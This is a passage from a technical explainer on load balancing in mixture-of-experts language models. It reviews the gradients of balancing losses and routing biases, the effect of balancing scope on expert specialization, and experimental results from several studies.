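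The caveat about workloads applies best to neural networks. Equal hours are attractive in a firm because long hours are disproportionately tiring. The balancing loss in an MoE layer likewise favours equal loads, because it grows roughly with the sum of the squared loads. When there are few experts and the domains differ in size, equal loads can force experts to mix domains. Adding experts can avoid this. With ten experts instead of four, seven could handle English and one each Welsh, Basque and Maltese, and every load would be 0.1. Balance and clear roles are therefore compatible in such a layer, though training may not find this arrangement.

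The result about unmeasured tasks carries over in a weaker form. Neither the prediction loss nor the balancing loss rewards roles that a person can understand, so interpretability goes unrewarded, like curiosity in the teacher example. An expert has no hours to move from one task to another, but both losses act on the same router weights, and a change that improves one may worsen the other. Whether interpretability suffers depends on whether it is a substitute for balance or a complement. It is plausibly a complement when balancing prevents a collapse that would leave most experts undertrained, but it becomes a substitute when meeting the load target requires sending unrelated text to the same expert. Incentive theory allows for both cases but cannot predict the point at which a complement becomes a substitute, because that depends on the gradients of the particular losses.

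## What the mathematics of balancing predicts

Whether balancing helps or harms clear roles for experts depends on the gradients, which can be worked out by hand for the usual losses. Without balancing, the prediction loss tends to match each router vector to its expert. Unlike a routing bias, a balancing loss also updates the router vector using tokens that its expert never processed.

### Why a router vector matches its expert

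A neuron in an expert starts from a dot product u·x between its input weights u and the token's hidden state x. (Current experts compute two such products per neuron, called gate and up, and the argument applies to each.) The router's score for expert i is also a dot product, rᵢ·x. When a token goes to expert i, the chain rule therefore gives both gradients the same form:

gradient for u = δ·x

gradient for rᵢ = γ·x

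Here δ is the rate at which the loss changes with u·x, and γ is the rate at which it changes with the router's score. Both are single numbers, so they affect only the size and sign of each update, which always lies along x.

Ahrac and colleagues call the result geometric coupling. Under plain gradient descent, the router's vector for an expert and the vector of a neuron in that expert each equal their starting value plus a weighted sum of the hidden states sent to the expert. The hidden states are the same in both sums, but the weights differ. Suppose an expert receives tokens with hidden states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and both vectors start at zero. If the router's weights are 0.2 and 0.1, its vector becomes (0.28, 0.06). If the neuron's weights are −0.1 and −0.3, its vector becomes (−0.34, −0.18), which points almost the opposite way. Both vectors still respond to the same kind of token,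 since another token like these gets a high router score and a large negative value in the neuron.

The derivation requires that tokens not sent to expert i don't change rᵢ. This is true if the weights on the selected experts depend only on those experts' scores, as Ahrac and colleagues assume. Some layers instead apply the softmax to all N scores and use the selected probabilities without rescaling them. Each probability then depends on every score, so the gradient of the prediction loss also updates the router vectors of unselected experts. The result also depends on the optimizer. AdamW, a common choice, rescales each coordinate separately, which turns the updates away from the direction of x. Coupling is then likely but not guaranteed.

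Ahrac and colleagues looked for coupling in released models by feeding 1,000 Wikipedia titles to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In all three, a selected expert's neurons tended to take larger values when its router score was higher. In OLMoE, selected experts also responded more strongly than unselected ones in all 16 layers, through both the gate and the up weights. In Qwen this was true only of the gate weights, and in DeepSeek it was clear only for the up weights.

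They also removed the router's direction from the selected experts' input in OLMoE, one layer at a time, without changing the routing. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the prediction loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical perpendicular direction drawn from the same experts' weights. The router's direction was usually among the most damaging to remove, but it ranked first in only one layer. They also trained a model whose router vectors were running averages of the hidden states each expert had received. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was only 2.6% higher than with a learned router (15.40 against 15.01). The gap was largest for rare tokens and for those that fell between two experts, which an average represents poorly.

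Coupling explains how a role can persist, but the router also needs a reason to prefer one expert. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, derive one for a simplified layer, in which the loss L is the average of the experts' separate losses ℓᵢ, weighted by the router's probabilities:

gradient for the score of expert i = pᵢ·(ℓᵢ − L)

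If two experts have probabilities of 0.5 and losses of 2.0 and 2.2, then L is 2.1 and the gradients are −0.05 and +0.05. Training raises the better expert's score and lowers the other's. The better expert then receives more of the tokens it handles well, and they make up a larger share of its training data.

Hu and colleagues also give a lower bound on how much purity helps an expert improve on the tokens where it is the best expert. Suppose 99% of an expert's training weight falls on such tokens, its loss can never exceed 10, and training lowers its average loss by 0.3. Its loss on those tokens must then fall by at least 0.3 − 0.01·10 = 0.2. Specialization can reinforce itself in this way, but the argument assumes that each expert is already the best on some tokens. If one expert is slightly better at everything, the same gradient leads towards routing collapse.

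### Updates from tokens that went elsewhere

The balancing loss reaches every router vector because it contains Pᵢ, the average probability of expert i, which comes from a softmax over all the experts. Hou and Yurtsever write its gradient in terms of the load error:

eᵢ = 1 − N·fᵢ

An expert with its fair share has an error of 0, an unused expert has an error of 1, and one with twice its share has an error of −1. For a single token, the gradient of the balancing loss with respect to the score of expert i is

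(α/T)·pᵢ·(ē − eᵢ)

where α is the coefficient of the loss, T is the number of tokens in the balancing scope, and ē is the average load error weighted by this token's probabilities.

Suppose the loads are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, each token uses one expert, and a token has probabilities of 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. Then ē is −0.94, and the gradients, leaving out the factor α/T, are:

| Expert | Load error | Probability | Gradient for the score | Movement of the router vector |
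|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (selected) | −1.8 | 0.64 | +0.55 | away from x |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.23 | −0.35 | towards x |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.15 | towards x |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.03 | −0.05 | towards x |

Experts 2, 3 and 4 never process this token, but their router vectors move towards it. As a result, the vectors no longer reflect only what their experts have processed, which is the interference that Ahrac and colleagues describe.

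When the load is exactly even, every eᵢ is 0 and the gradient disappears, so their claim that the coefficient on x is never zero is too strong. Real loads are rarely exactly even, because the mix of text changes from batch to batch. In one of Hou and Yurtsever's configurations, the fair share was 4,096 tokens, and the typical expert's load had a standard deviation of about 300, five times what independent random choices would produce. Errors that change sign between batches push a router vector back and forth, and much of that movement cancels out. The interference builds up when the same experts stay overloaded, because each batch then pushes in the same direction.

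Ahrac and colleagues suggest that this build-up makes the router vectors alike. Hidden states have a non-zero average, so all the vectors could absorb the same average direction, and in their experiment the router vectors were nearly three times as similar with the balancing loss as without it. However, the four gradients in the table add up to zero, as they do for every token, because adding the same amount to all the scores leaves a softmax unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, the balancing loss therefore cannot move all the router vectors in a common direction. AdamW's rescaling could upset this cancellation. The router z-loss could also produce a common direction, since it pushes all of a token's scores the same way, and the model with the balancing loss used a z-loss as well, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

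Nor does a balancing loss always destroy coupling. OLMoE, whose selected experts responded more strongly in every layer, was itself trained with one.

### Balancing as feedback control

Hou and Yurtsever compare balancing methods with the controllers used to hold a temperature or a speed steady. In proportional control, a heater's power is proportional to the gap between the desired and the actual temperature. On a cold day the heater never quite closes the gap, because with no gap it would switch off. Integral control sets the power by adding up all past gaps, so the power keeps rising until the gap is gone and then stays where it is.

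A balancing loss works like proportional control, because its gradient depends only on the current load error. If the prediction loss keeps pulling tokens towards a favoured expert, the router settles where the two gradients cancel. The balancing gradient is proportional to the error times the loss coefficient α, so the remaining error is proportional to 1/α, and no finite α removes it completely. If a coefficient of 0.01 leaves the busiest expert 50% above its fair share, then 0.02 leaves it about 25% above and 0.1 leaves it about 5% above.

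A larger coefficient α does not reduce the interference either. At the settling point, the balancing gradient must be as strong as the pull it opposes, so a larger α only lets a smaller imbalance produce the same gradient. The interference fades if the pull weakens, for example when neglected experts catch up with the favoured one. It would not fade in the layer with one expert per language, because English would still make up 70% of the text.

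The comparison with proportional control is loose. Corrections from the balancing loss accumulate in the router's weights, as they would under integral control, so Hou and Yurtsever base their interpretation on where the router settles. They also treat each score as if training could adjust it separately, although all tokens share the same router vectors.

Bias balancing is integral control applied to the sign of the error. An expert's offset rises by a fixed step after each batch in which the expert was underused and falls by the same step after each batch in which it was overused. The offset is the sum of these steps. It can stay large when the error is zero, so it can cancel a lasting preference completely. But the updates ignore the size of the error. Suppose an expert receives 1.9 times its fair share in half the batches and 0.9 times in the other half. Its offset rises and falls equally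 often, so it never drifts, even though the expert's average load is 40% too high.

Hou and Yurtsever therefore replaced the sign with the error itself. With 64 experts, after the switch to computer code, MaxVio was 1.27 under the balancing loss, 0.80 under the sign rule and 0.40 under their version, with nearly identical perplexity. They also tested a purely proportional offset, which reached 2.86 at best, against 6.08 without balancing. Making it ten times stronger raised MaxVio to 5.33 because the offset overshot in alternate directions. These results support integral control as a way to even out load, but don't show that it produces clearer roles.

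A bias sends no gradient to the router, so it preserves the coupling between a router vector and its expert. But both can still be trained on the same mixture of text. When biases send English text to the Welsh expert, the expert's neurons and its router vector both learn from the English text, so they still match.

### Directions that all tokens share

The balancing loss also affects which features of a token the router can use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, split each hidden state into a part μ that all tokens share and a part ξ that differs between tokens and averages out to zero:

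x = μ + ξ

The analysis assumes that the router's scores are small, which makes the softmax almost linear. An expert's probability is then about 1/N + (its score − the average score)/N. Averaged over many tokens, the ξ parts cancel, so the average probability of expert i depends only on rᵢ·μ. This average equals 1/N for every expert only if rᵢ·μ is the same for all of them. A router trained for balance alone must therefore stop using μ to choose between experts.

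If two tokens are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their mean μ is (3, 0). Router vectors of (0.1, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) give the first token scores of 0.4 and −0.1, and the second 0.2 and 0.1. Expert 1 scores higher on both tokens because the shared part, μ, adds 0.3 to its score and nothing to expert 2's. If both router vectors have 0.05 as their first entry, the scores become 0.25 and 0.05 for the first token, and 0.05 and 0.25 for the second, so each expert gets one token. Balancing has removed the score difference that came from μ, and the router can now choose based on how the tokens differ.

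In this solution, both router vectors still contain an equal amount of μ. If that amount were large, the vectors would be very similar without affecting the choice of expert, so similar router vectors are weak evidence that a router has lost information.

The balancing scope determines which features count as shared. Suppose hidden states have three entries: the first is always 1, the second is +1 for code and −1 for law, and the third varies within both domains. In a batch that is half code and half law, μ is (1, 0, 0), and the router can still separate the domains. In a batch of code alone, μ is (1, 1, 0), and in a batch of law alone it is (1, −1, 0). If load must be even in each single-domain batch, all the router vectors must give the same score to (1, 1, 0), and likewise for (1, −1, 0). Their second entries must then be equal, so routing can depend only on the third entry of the hidden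 state and not on the domain.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give a less strict version of this argument. They argue that the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, which stops the router from finding the informative directions. They offer this as a possible explanation for earlier reports that balancing over small batches weakens specialization, but they trained no models to test it. Their proof also simplifies the problem by using the squared distance from equal probabilities instead of the standard balancing loss and by leaving out the prediction loss. They expect real routers to reduce the influence of shared directions, not ignore them.

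This pattern does appear in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss. Its tokens become more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 its router outputs do not, because the router responds less to the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, trained without a balancing loss, shows no such reduction in its router's response. However, its developers also used a different optimizer, and its tokens don't grow more alike with depth, so there was less of a shared direction to reduce. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight share an architecture and show the same contrast, but they also differ in both optimizer and balancing method.

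### Balanced experts can specialize, in principle

Hu and colleagues argue that balance and specialization need not conflict. Their Proposition C.6 covers layers that send each token to one expert. A batch of tokens can be sorted by position along any direction in the space of hidden states, then cut into N equal blocks, one for each of the N experts. With eight tokens and four experts, each block has two tokens. Each block lies in its own slab of the space, so every expert gets a separate, connected region and an equal number of tokens.

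The proof works for any direction, even a meaningless one. It never uses the experts' outputs, so it doesn't ensure that tokens in the same slab need the same processing. It also constructs neither a router nor strongly orthogonal experts, meaning experts whose activations on a token have almost nothing in common, though Hu and colleagues present the result as showing that perfect balance is possible even with such experts. A router with offsets could produce the slabs, but its vectors would differ only along the chosen direction, so at most two of them could be at right angles to each other. A companion proof, about consistent paths through successive layers, balances the load by assigning tokens to experts in rotation by their position in the batch, regardless of content.

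The proposition shows that experts can have separate territories even when load is even. The layer whose four experts each performed a different operation is a more convincing example, because its experts' roles were useful. Neither example shows whether training would find such an arrangement.

### A test in which the true experts are known

Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, study a problem where the right division of labour is known because they generate the data. Each input belongs to one of m clusters, and each cluster has its own linear rule for mapping inputs to outputs. Training has to discover the clusters and the rules together. They prove that when the clusters are well separated, training without a balancing penalty reaches a good solution if it starts with somewhat more experts than clusters, on the order of m·log m. The extra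 experts make it likely that at least one starts near each cluster.

They then tested the effect of a balancing penalty, using six clusters and 16 experts. The penalty was λ times the mismatch between the router's average use of the experts and equal use, measured by KL divergence. A run succeeded if the KL divergence between the true and learned data distributions was at most 0.02 on new data at each of the last three checks. This setting is much simpler than a language model. The inputs have ten dimensions, and the router weighs all the experts instead of selecting a few.

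Candocia and colleagues measured how many experts the router used by calculating an effective number, 1 divided by the sum of the squared loads. For loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. If the router's probabilities match the loads, the standard balancing loss equals N divided by this number, so minimizing the loss raises the effective number towards N.

| | Six equally common clusters | Clusters of unequal size |
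|---|---|---|
| Effective number of true clusters | 6 | 3.79 |
| Effective experts, no penalty | 6.09 | 3.82 |
| Effective experts, λ = 0.1 | about 7.0 | about 5.4 |
| Success rate, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Success rate, λ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Success rate, λ of 0.4 or more | 0.25–0.45 | 0.25–0.45 |

Without a penalty, the router's use of experts matched the true clusters almost exactly, and the surplus experts went unused. A mild penalty increased the number of experts used without lowering the success rate. With a strong penalty, most of the 20 runs failed, even when the clusters were equally common.

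These failures were avoidable, because the experts could be nearly balanced and still divide the labour accurately. With six equally common clusters, two could have two experts each and the other four could have three each. The loads would be 1/12 or 1/18, and the effective number of experts would be 15.4 out of a possible 16. If the experts within each cluster were copies of one another, the model would fit the data perfectly. At λ = 0.4, the small remaining imbalance would add only about 0.007 to the loss. The best solution to the penalized problem therefore has an error of at most 0.007, sampling error aside, well within the limit of 0.02. But the penalty made such a solution harder to reach, and the runs that failed at this strength had not found it after 10,000 updates.

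Even that ideal solution would contain ten redundant experts. When Candocia and colleagues pruned their models to keep only the experts with the largest weights, without retraining, models trained without a penalty needed about six experts to reach their full accuracy, while those trained with a strong penalty needed nearly all 16. These averages include the failed runs, so the difference reflects poor fits as well as work spread over more experts.

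## Experiments on how widely balance is demanded

The scope over which load is balanced can determine whether the balancing loss penalises a clear division of labour. Suppose four experts serve two sequences of equal length, one of code and one of prose. The code tokens are split evenly between experts 1 and 2, and the prose tokens between experts 3 and 4. If each expert's average probability equals its load, the balancing loss for either sequence alone is 4·(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. If the loss is computed over both sequences together, every load is 0.25 and the loss is 1, its minimum.

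A router that spread both sequences evenly over all four experts would score 1 with either scope. Pooling therefore removes the penalty for separating code from prose but does not reward it, so the separation has to come from the prediction loss. Pooling also does not help if the corpus itself is uneven. The layer with one expert per language still scores 2.08 on a batch of any size that matches its corpus.

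### From a few sequences to a whole batch

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training frameworks calculated the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch. When the model is large, a micro-batch holds only a few sequences, often all from one domain. The loss then requires balance within almost every sequence, which makes the router less likely to use the features that identify a domain.

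Qiu and colleagues' remedy is for the devices to share their counts. Each device j then calculates

loss on device j = N·Σ f̄ᵢ·Pᵢⱼ

where f̄ᵢ is the load of expert i over the whole batch and Pᵢⱼ is its average probability on device j. In the example, with one sequence on each device, every f̄ᵢ is 0.25. The probabilities add up to 1, so the loss is 1 on both devices whatever the router does, and it has no gradient. If the code device used its own counts of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the loss would push code towards experts 3 and 4. Sharing is cheap because a device sends only one number per expert. When there are too few devices to hold the whole batch at once, they process it in rounds and add up the counts in a buffer until the next weight update.

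Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes, with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters, of which each token uses 0.6, 2.54 and 6.6 billion. The smallest model has 64 experts per layer and the others have 160. The training text included several languages, mathematics and general knowledge, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. No expert had a capacity limit. The table shows what happened when the scope of the balancing loss became wider:

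| Parameters | Training tokens | Scope in sequences | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128, with buffer | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

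Perplexity here is an average over eight kinds of held-out text, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. All three improved in every comparison, but the benchmark scores are noisy. After 400 billion tokens, the smallest model scored 28.8 on GSM8K with a scope of 128 sequences but only 25.4 with 512. Perplexity is steadier, and in a finer series of runs it fell at each step from 2 sequences to 512, by 0.185 in total, with smaller gains beyond 128. Widening the scope from 2 to 8 sequences helped more than letting each token use six experts instead of four, even though using six requires 50% more expert computation.

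Qiu and colleagues looked for specialised roles by counting how often each expert was selected for tokens from a given domain. With micro-batch balancing, most experts were selected about equally often for English literature. A few stood out slightly on code and mathematics, but none had a frequency above 0.15. With global-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Related domains, such as Chinese law, Chinese literature and Chinese instruction data, also relied on many of the same experts, few of which were among those selected most often for code. Fewer experts stood out on general English text.

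Under global balancing, the router also gave its selected experts a larger total probability at every layer. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the prediction task had more influence on routing, since the balancing loss and the z-loss both push probabilities towards equality. But balancing over a wider scope weakens that push, so this total could rise even if the selected experts were no better suited to the text.

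### Diversity, strength and timing

Counts from a whole batch cover more kinds of text than counts from a micro-batch, and they are less noisy because they cover more tokens. Either difference could explain why global counts give lower perplexity. Qiu and colleagues separated the two with a shuffled control, which calculated the loads from a random sample of the global batch containing only as many tokens as a micro-batch. With 3.4 billion parameters and 120 billion training tokens, perplexity was 8.167 with micro-batch counts, 8.038 with global counts and 8.041 with the shuffled sample. In the runs on 400 billion tokens, the figures were 7.383, 7.198 and 7.214. The shuffled sample achieved 98% of the gain from global counts in the first case and 91% in the second, so diversity explains nearly all of the gain.

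Another possibility is that the narrow loss was too strong. Lowering its coefficient from 0.008 to 0.004 reduced perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, and lowering it to 0.001 gave 8.159. The best of these settings achieved only a tenth of the improvement that the wider scope gave at the original coefficient.

Qiu and colleagues also changed the scope in the middle of training, in runs of 100,000 steps:

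| Scope in sequences | Final perplexity | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 | 0% |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 | 33% |
| 2, then 512 from step 30,000 | 7.297 | 47% |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 | 54% |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 | 100% |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 | 5% |

Switching to the wide scope at step 10,000 brought 54% of the gain, compared with the 90% expected if every step contributed equally, so the first tenth of training matters far more than its length suggests. Soon after each switch, the balancing loss dropped to about the level of a run that had used the wide scope throughout. The router therefore met the new target quickly, but the gain took longer to appear. Qiu and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that routing choices settle early in training.

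Early settling can't fully explain the results, because the reverse switch erased almost all the benefit of 50,000 steps with a wide scope. Experts' roles may be hard to sharpen late in training but still easy to break up. This is an inference from perplexity, because the switching experiments did not measure which experts served which domains.

Global balancing also slows training. Even when load is balanced over the whole batch, micro-batches that contain mostly code can overload the devices that hold the code experts. In the largest model, a training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55, or 5.8% longer. Communication accounted for about one percentage point of this, and uneven local load for most of the rest. Qiu and colleagues then added a micro-batch loss with 1% of the global loss's weight, starting at step 20,000. This cut the slowdown to 2.6% but raised perplexity from 5.779 to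 5.795, losing about a fifth of the improvement over micro-batch balancing.

### Is it the scope or the mechanism?

Bias balancing normally counts load over a whole batch, whereas balancing losses have often been applied to single sequences or micro-batches. A comparison of the usual versions therefore varies both the balancing method and the set of tokens over which load is balanced. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes one comparison that varies both and another that separates them.

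In the mixed comparison, DeepSeek's engineers replaced all the balancing losses in two models with bias balancing. One model had 15.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had 228.7 billion parameters and was trained on 578 billion tokens. The error on held-out text, measured in bits per byte, fell from 0.727 to 0.724 in the smaller model and from 0.656 to 0.652 in the larger one. Most benchmark scores rose. The larger model's score on a programming test, for example, rose from 40.2 to 46.3, though its MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

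To find out why, the engineers compared three ways of balancing smaller models:

| Balancing method | Validation loss, 1 billion parameters | Validation loss, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss within each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Loss over the whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Bias balancing over the whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |

The difference disappeared once the loss had the same scope as the bias and achieved a similar balance. The gains from bias balancing therefore seem to come from its scope, at least for prediction.

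The report's evidence about experts' roles is less clear. It plots expert load on three domains for two 16-billion-parameter models, one trained with a balancing loss and one with bias balancing. The model with bias balancing shows more specialization, but the models again differ in both the scope of balancing and the mechanism, so the plots don't show which caused the difference. Expert-load data for a model trained with the batch-wide loss could have separated the two effects, but the report gives only the validation loss for that method.

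Qiu and colleagues tried bias balancing at two scopes in their smallest model. Perplexity was 8.521 with a scope of 4 sequences and 8.080 with 512. With a balancing loss instead, it was 8.167 and 8.038. Widening the scope helped both methods, but the bias did much worse than the loss at the narrow scope and only slightly worse at the wide one, so the choice of method is minor only when the scope is wide. The comparison isn't exact, because the models with a bias used a sigmoid in the router and the others used a softmax.

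In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test in which they knew what a good division by domain looked like. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Each language made up an equal share of the text, and each sequence was in one language. Each token used 4 of 32 experts, so every language could have four experts to itself while the load stayed balanced across experts.

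They measured specialization by routing purity:

purity = average over experts of (tokens from the expert's most common language / all its tokens)

An expert that serves one language has a purity of 1, and one that serves all eight equally has a purity of 0.125. The measure leaves out tokens such as digits and punctuation that occur in every language. This exclusion matters because complete separation by domain was not the best arrangement, even on text designed to suit it. Falke and colleagues showed this with routers that reserved four experts for each language. The model predicted worse than models with learned routing when the reservation applied to every token, but better than all of them when it applied only to the half of the tokens most typical of their language.

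Falke and colleagues compared 98 configurations that differed in method, scope and strength. With a scope of one sequence, weakening the balancing loss raised purity but left more experts underused, and the trade-off was almost linear. With wider scopes, the router could achieve high purity and use all its experts. With a wide enough scope, the balancing loss, bias balancing and two algorithms that assign tokens to experts all worked well. They tested bias balancing only at the widest scope, so this experiment does not help explain why it did so badly with a narrow one.

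The pattern held when the number of experts differed from the number of languages, and also in a deeper model. In the deeper model, purity was low in the first MoE layer and highest in the last with every method, so a single purity figure for a whole model can hide differences between layers.

Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, using a balancing loss with scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. The experts were about equally well used at all three scopes, but wider scopes gave a lower validation loss. The gains were largest on scientific papers and mathematics and smaller on general web text. One would expect this if the experts had become more specialized, but the researchers could not measure purity here because it requires known domains.

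Engineers could instead mix several domains within each sequence, which would make even a narrow scope more diverse. Falke and colleagues expect little benefit from this, because documents in their ordinary training text average 1,650 tokens. An 8,192-token sequence therefore holds only about five documents, while a global batch holds hundreds or thousands of sequences.

The effect of scope also appears in expert-choice routing, where each expert picks its tokens from a batch instead of each token picking its experts. In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026), the experts' preferences for particular domains became sharper as the batch grew from about 2,000 tokens to 512,000.

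### Frequent use and actual roles

These experiments measured specialization mainly by how often experts were selected in each domain. A narrow balancing loss largely prevents these frequencies from differing between domains, so they are expected to diverge when engineers widen its scope. The improvement in prediction is more informative because the loss's definition does not guarantee it.

Selection frequencies also don't show what an expert computes or whether another expert could replace it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate specialization more rigorously. A more direct test would be to label experts from their outputs, or remove them one at a time, in models that differ only in whether the balancing scope is narrow or wide.

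Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a conventional model with 128 experts per layer. They apparently used global balancing, since they list micro-batch balancing among the outdated features of an earlier model. For each subject area in two knowledge benchmarks, they kept only the most relevant experts. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when they kept a quarter of the experts, and by about 15 points when they kept an eighth. The experts tended to specialise in low-level patterns, such as prepositions and punctuation. So a domain can use certain experts more and still depend on many others. There was no matching model with micro-batch balancing, so the result doesn't show how much global balancing helped.

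The same researchers tried to make all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. With micro-batch balancing, training became unstable because the balancing loss spread each document's tokens over many experts while the pool confined them to a few. Balancing over many documents largely resolved this conflict. Balancing over a wide scope may therefore be more useful for enabling other methods of specialization than for producing specialization itself.

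There is some evidence that selection frequency can identify experts that matter. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that three models selected much more often for a particular subject, such as mathematics, than for general text. Raising the router's scores for these experts improved accuracy on problems presented as images by up to 3.17%. One of the models was Qwen3-VL. Xu and colleagues state that the Qwen3 architecture uses a global-batch loss, but they did not compare the model with a version balanced more narrowly.

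### Scopes in current use

By 2026, the main balancing method was commonly applied over a wide scope. Xu and colleagues contrast early frameworks, which balanced each micro-batch, with Qwen3's global-batch loss and the bias balancing in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) cites expert specialization as a reason for choosing a global-batch loss.

Many developers nevertheless keep a second, narrow objective. DeepSeek-V3 adjusted its offsets according to the load over a whole batch of up to 15,360 sequences, but it also had a balancing loss within each sequence, with a coefficient of 0.0001. As Li notes, it is therefore wrong to say that the model had no balancing loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using the same combination, with the same coefficient, to prevent extreme imbalance within single sequences. In that model's first three MoE layers, a fixed function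 of the token's identity picks the experts instead of learned routing, so balancing cannot affect which tokens they receive.

Other recent work uses stronger sequence losses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes bias balancing with a sequence loss of 0.0005, chosen to keep the load even on text unlike the pretraining mix. Batch-wide balancing is weak on such text because a router balanced over a varied corpus may overload a few experts when users send it mostly code. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of how to scale MoE models on real hardware, has no batch-level loss but sets the sequence loss to 0.001.

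Even these small coefficients may have a noticeable effect. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a micro-batch loss with a coefficient of 0.001 gave a perplexity of 8.159, far closer to the 8.167 of the full-strength narrow loss than to the 8.038 of global balancing. That loss was the only balancing method in those runs, so they are only loosely comparable to models that also use a bias. Still, a model described as balancing across the batch may also be under considerable pressure to balance each sequence, and the size of the coefficient could affect how far its experts separate by domain.

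## Experiments comparing a balancing loss with a routing bias

A balancing loss changes the router's weights, while a routing bias directly changes only which experts process a token. To compare their effects, Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models, one with the standard balancing loss and the other with a routing bias. Both models started from the same random weights and trained on about 50 billion tokens each. Each model had nine MoE layers, and each layer had two shared experts and 64 routed experts, six of which processed any given token.

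They then measured how similar the router's vectors were to one another. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The averages over all pairs of experts were:

| | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Routing bias | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

A component that all the router vectors in a layer share doesn't affect the choice of expert. If the vectors are equally long, their average similarity is almost exactly the fraction of their squared length that comes from this shared component. In the middle layer, what remains after removing it is 37% of the squared length with the balancing loss and 82% with the routing bias, so the remainder is about a third shorter with the loss. This brings the experts' scores closer together but doesn't necessarily change their order.

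The balancing loss also may not be the only cause, because the model trained with it had a z-loss as well. *Slicing and Dicing* reports that removing the z-loss had little impact on performance in preliminary runs, but the z-loss could still have affected the router's vectors. The balancing scope may have differed too, because each model trained on a single GPU, which has to process a batch of 2.36 million tokens in pieces. A loss calculated on each piece would have had a narrower scope than an offset updated once per batch.

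The claim that the loss breaks the coupling between a router vector and its expert needs a more direct test. Ahrac and colleagues measured this coupling during training in their bias-balanced model, as the correlation between router scores and the responses of the experts' neurons. The correlation rose early and then partly declined. In OLMoE, which had a balancing loss, it also declined after step 20,000 but stayed positive. Some weakening therefore occurs even when no balancing gradient reaches the router.

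### A router made of running averages

Ahrac and colleagues built a router that uses a running average of each expert's past tokens. It shows how far such averages can replace a learned router. They based it on K-means, a clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its points.

Each expert has a centre cᵢ, which moves slightly towards the average hidden state of the tokens it has just received:

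cᵢ ← 0.99·cᵢ + 0.01·(average of the new hidden states)

A token's score for an expert is its cosine similarity to the expert's centre, plus an offset set by the usual sign rule. This router has no parameters, whereas the learned routers have 590,000 across the nine layers.

| Router and balancing method | Perplexity, training text | Perplexity, held-out web text | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, balancing loss and z-loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 0.526 |
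| Learned, bias and a sequence loss | 15.03 | 20.44 | 0.102 |
| Learned, bias only | 15.01 | 20.40 | 0.084 |
| K-means, bias only | 15.40 | 21.01 | 0.037 |

The K-means router had the most even load. On the most frequent tokens, it predicted as well as the learned router with the same kind of offset, but on the rarest tenth its loss was 0.061 higher. The gap was nearly three times as large for tokens whose sixth and seventh choices of expert were almost tied as for those with a clear choice.

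A record of what each expert has already processed is enough to divide the work almost as well as a trained router does. Ahrac and colleagues present this as a test of their theory, not as a practical router, and they tried only one model configuration. The test also doesn't show what the tokens in each cluster have in common. Tokens with similar hidden states might share a subject, a part of speech or just a spelling, and researchers can't distinguish these possibilities using perplexity.

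### Balance with many experts

In the table above, the bias evens out the load much better than the loss does, but that advantage depends on the number of experts. *Slicing and Dicing* draws on more than 2,000 training runs, with up to 1,024 experts per layer and 10 to 300 million active parameters. It tests each combination of two balancing-loss coefficients, 0.01 and 0.0001, and two step sizes for the bias, 0.001 and zero. Every run had some balancing loss, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a bias to a loss rather than replacing the loss with a bias.

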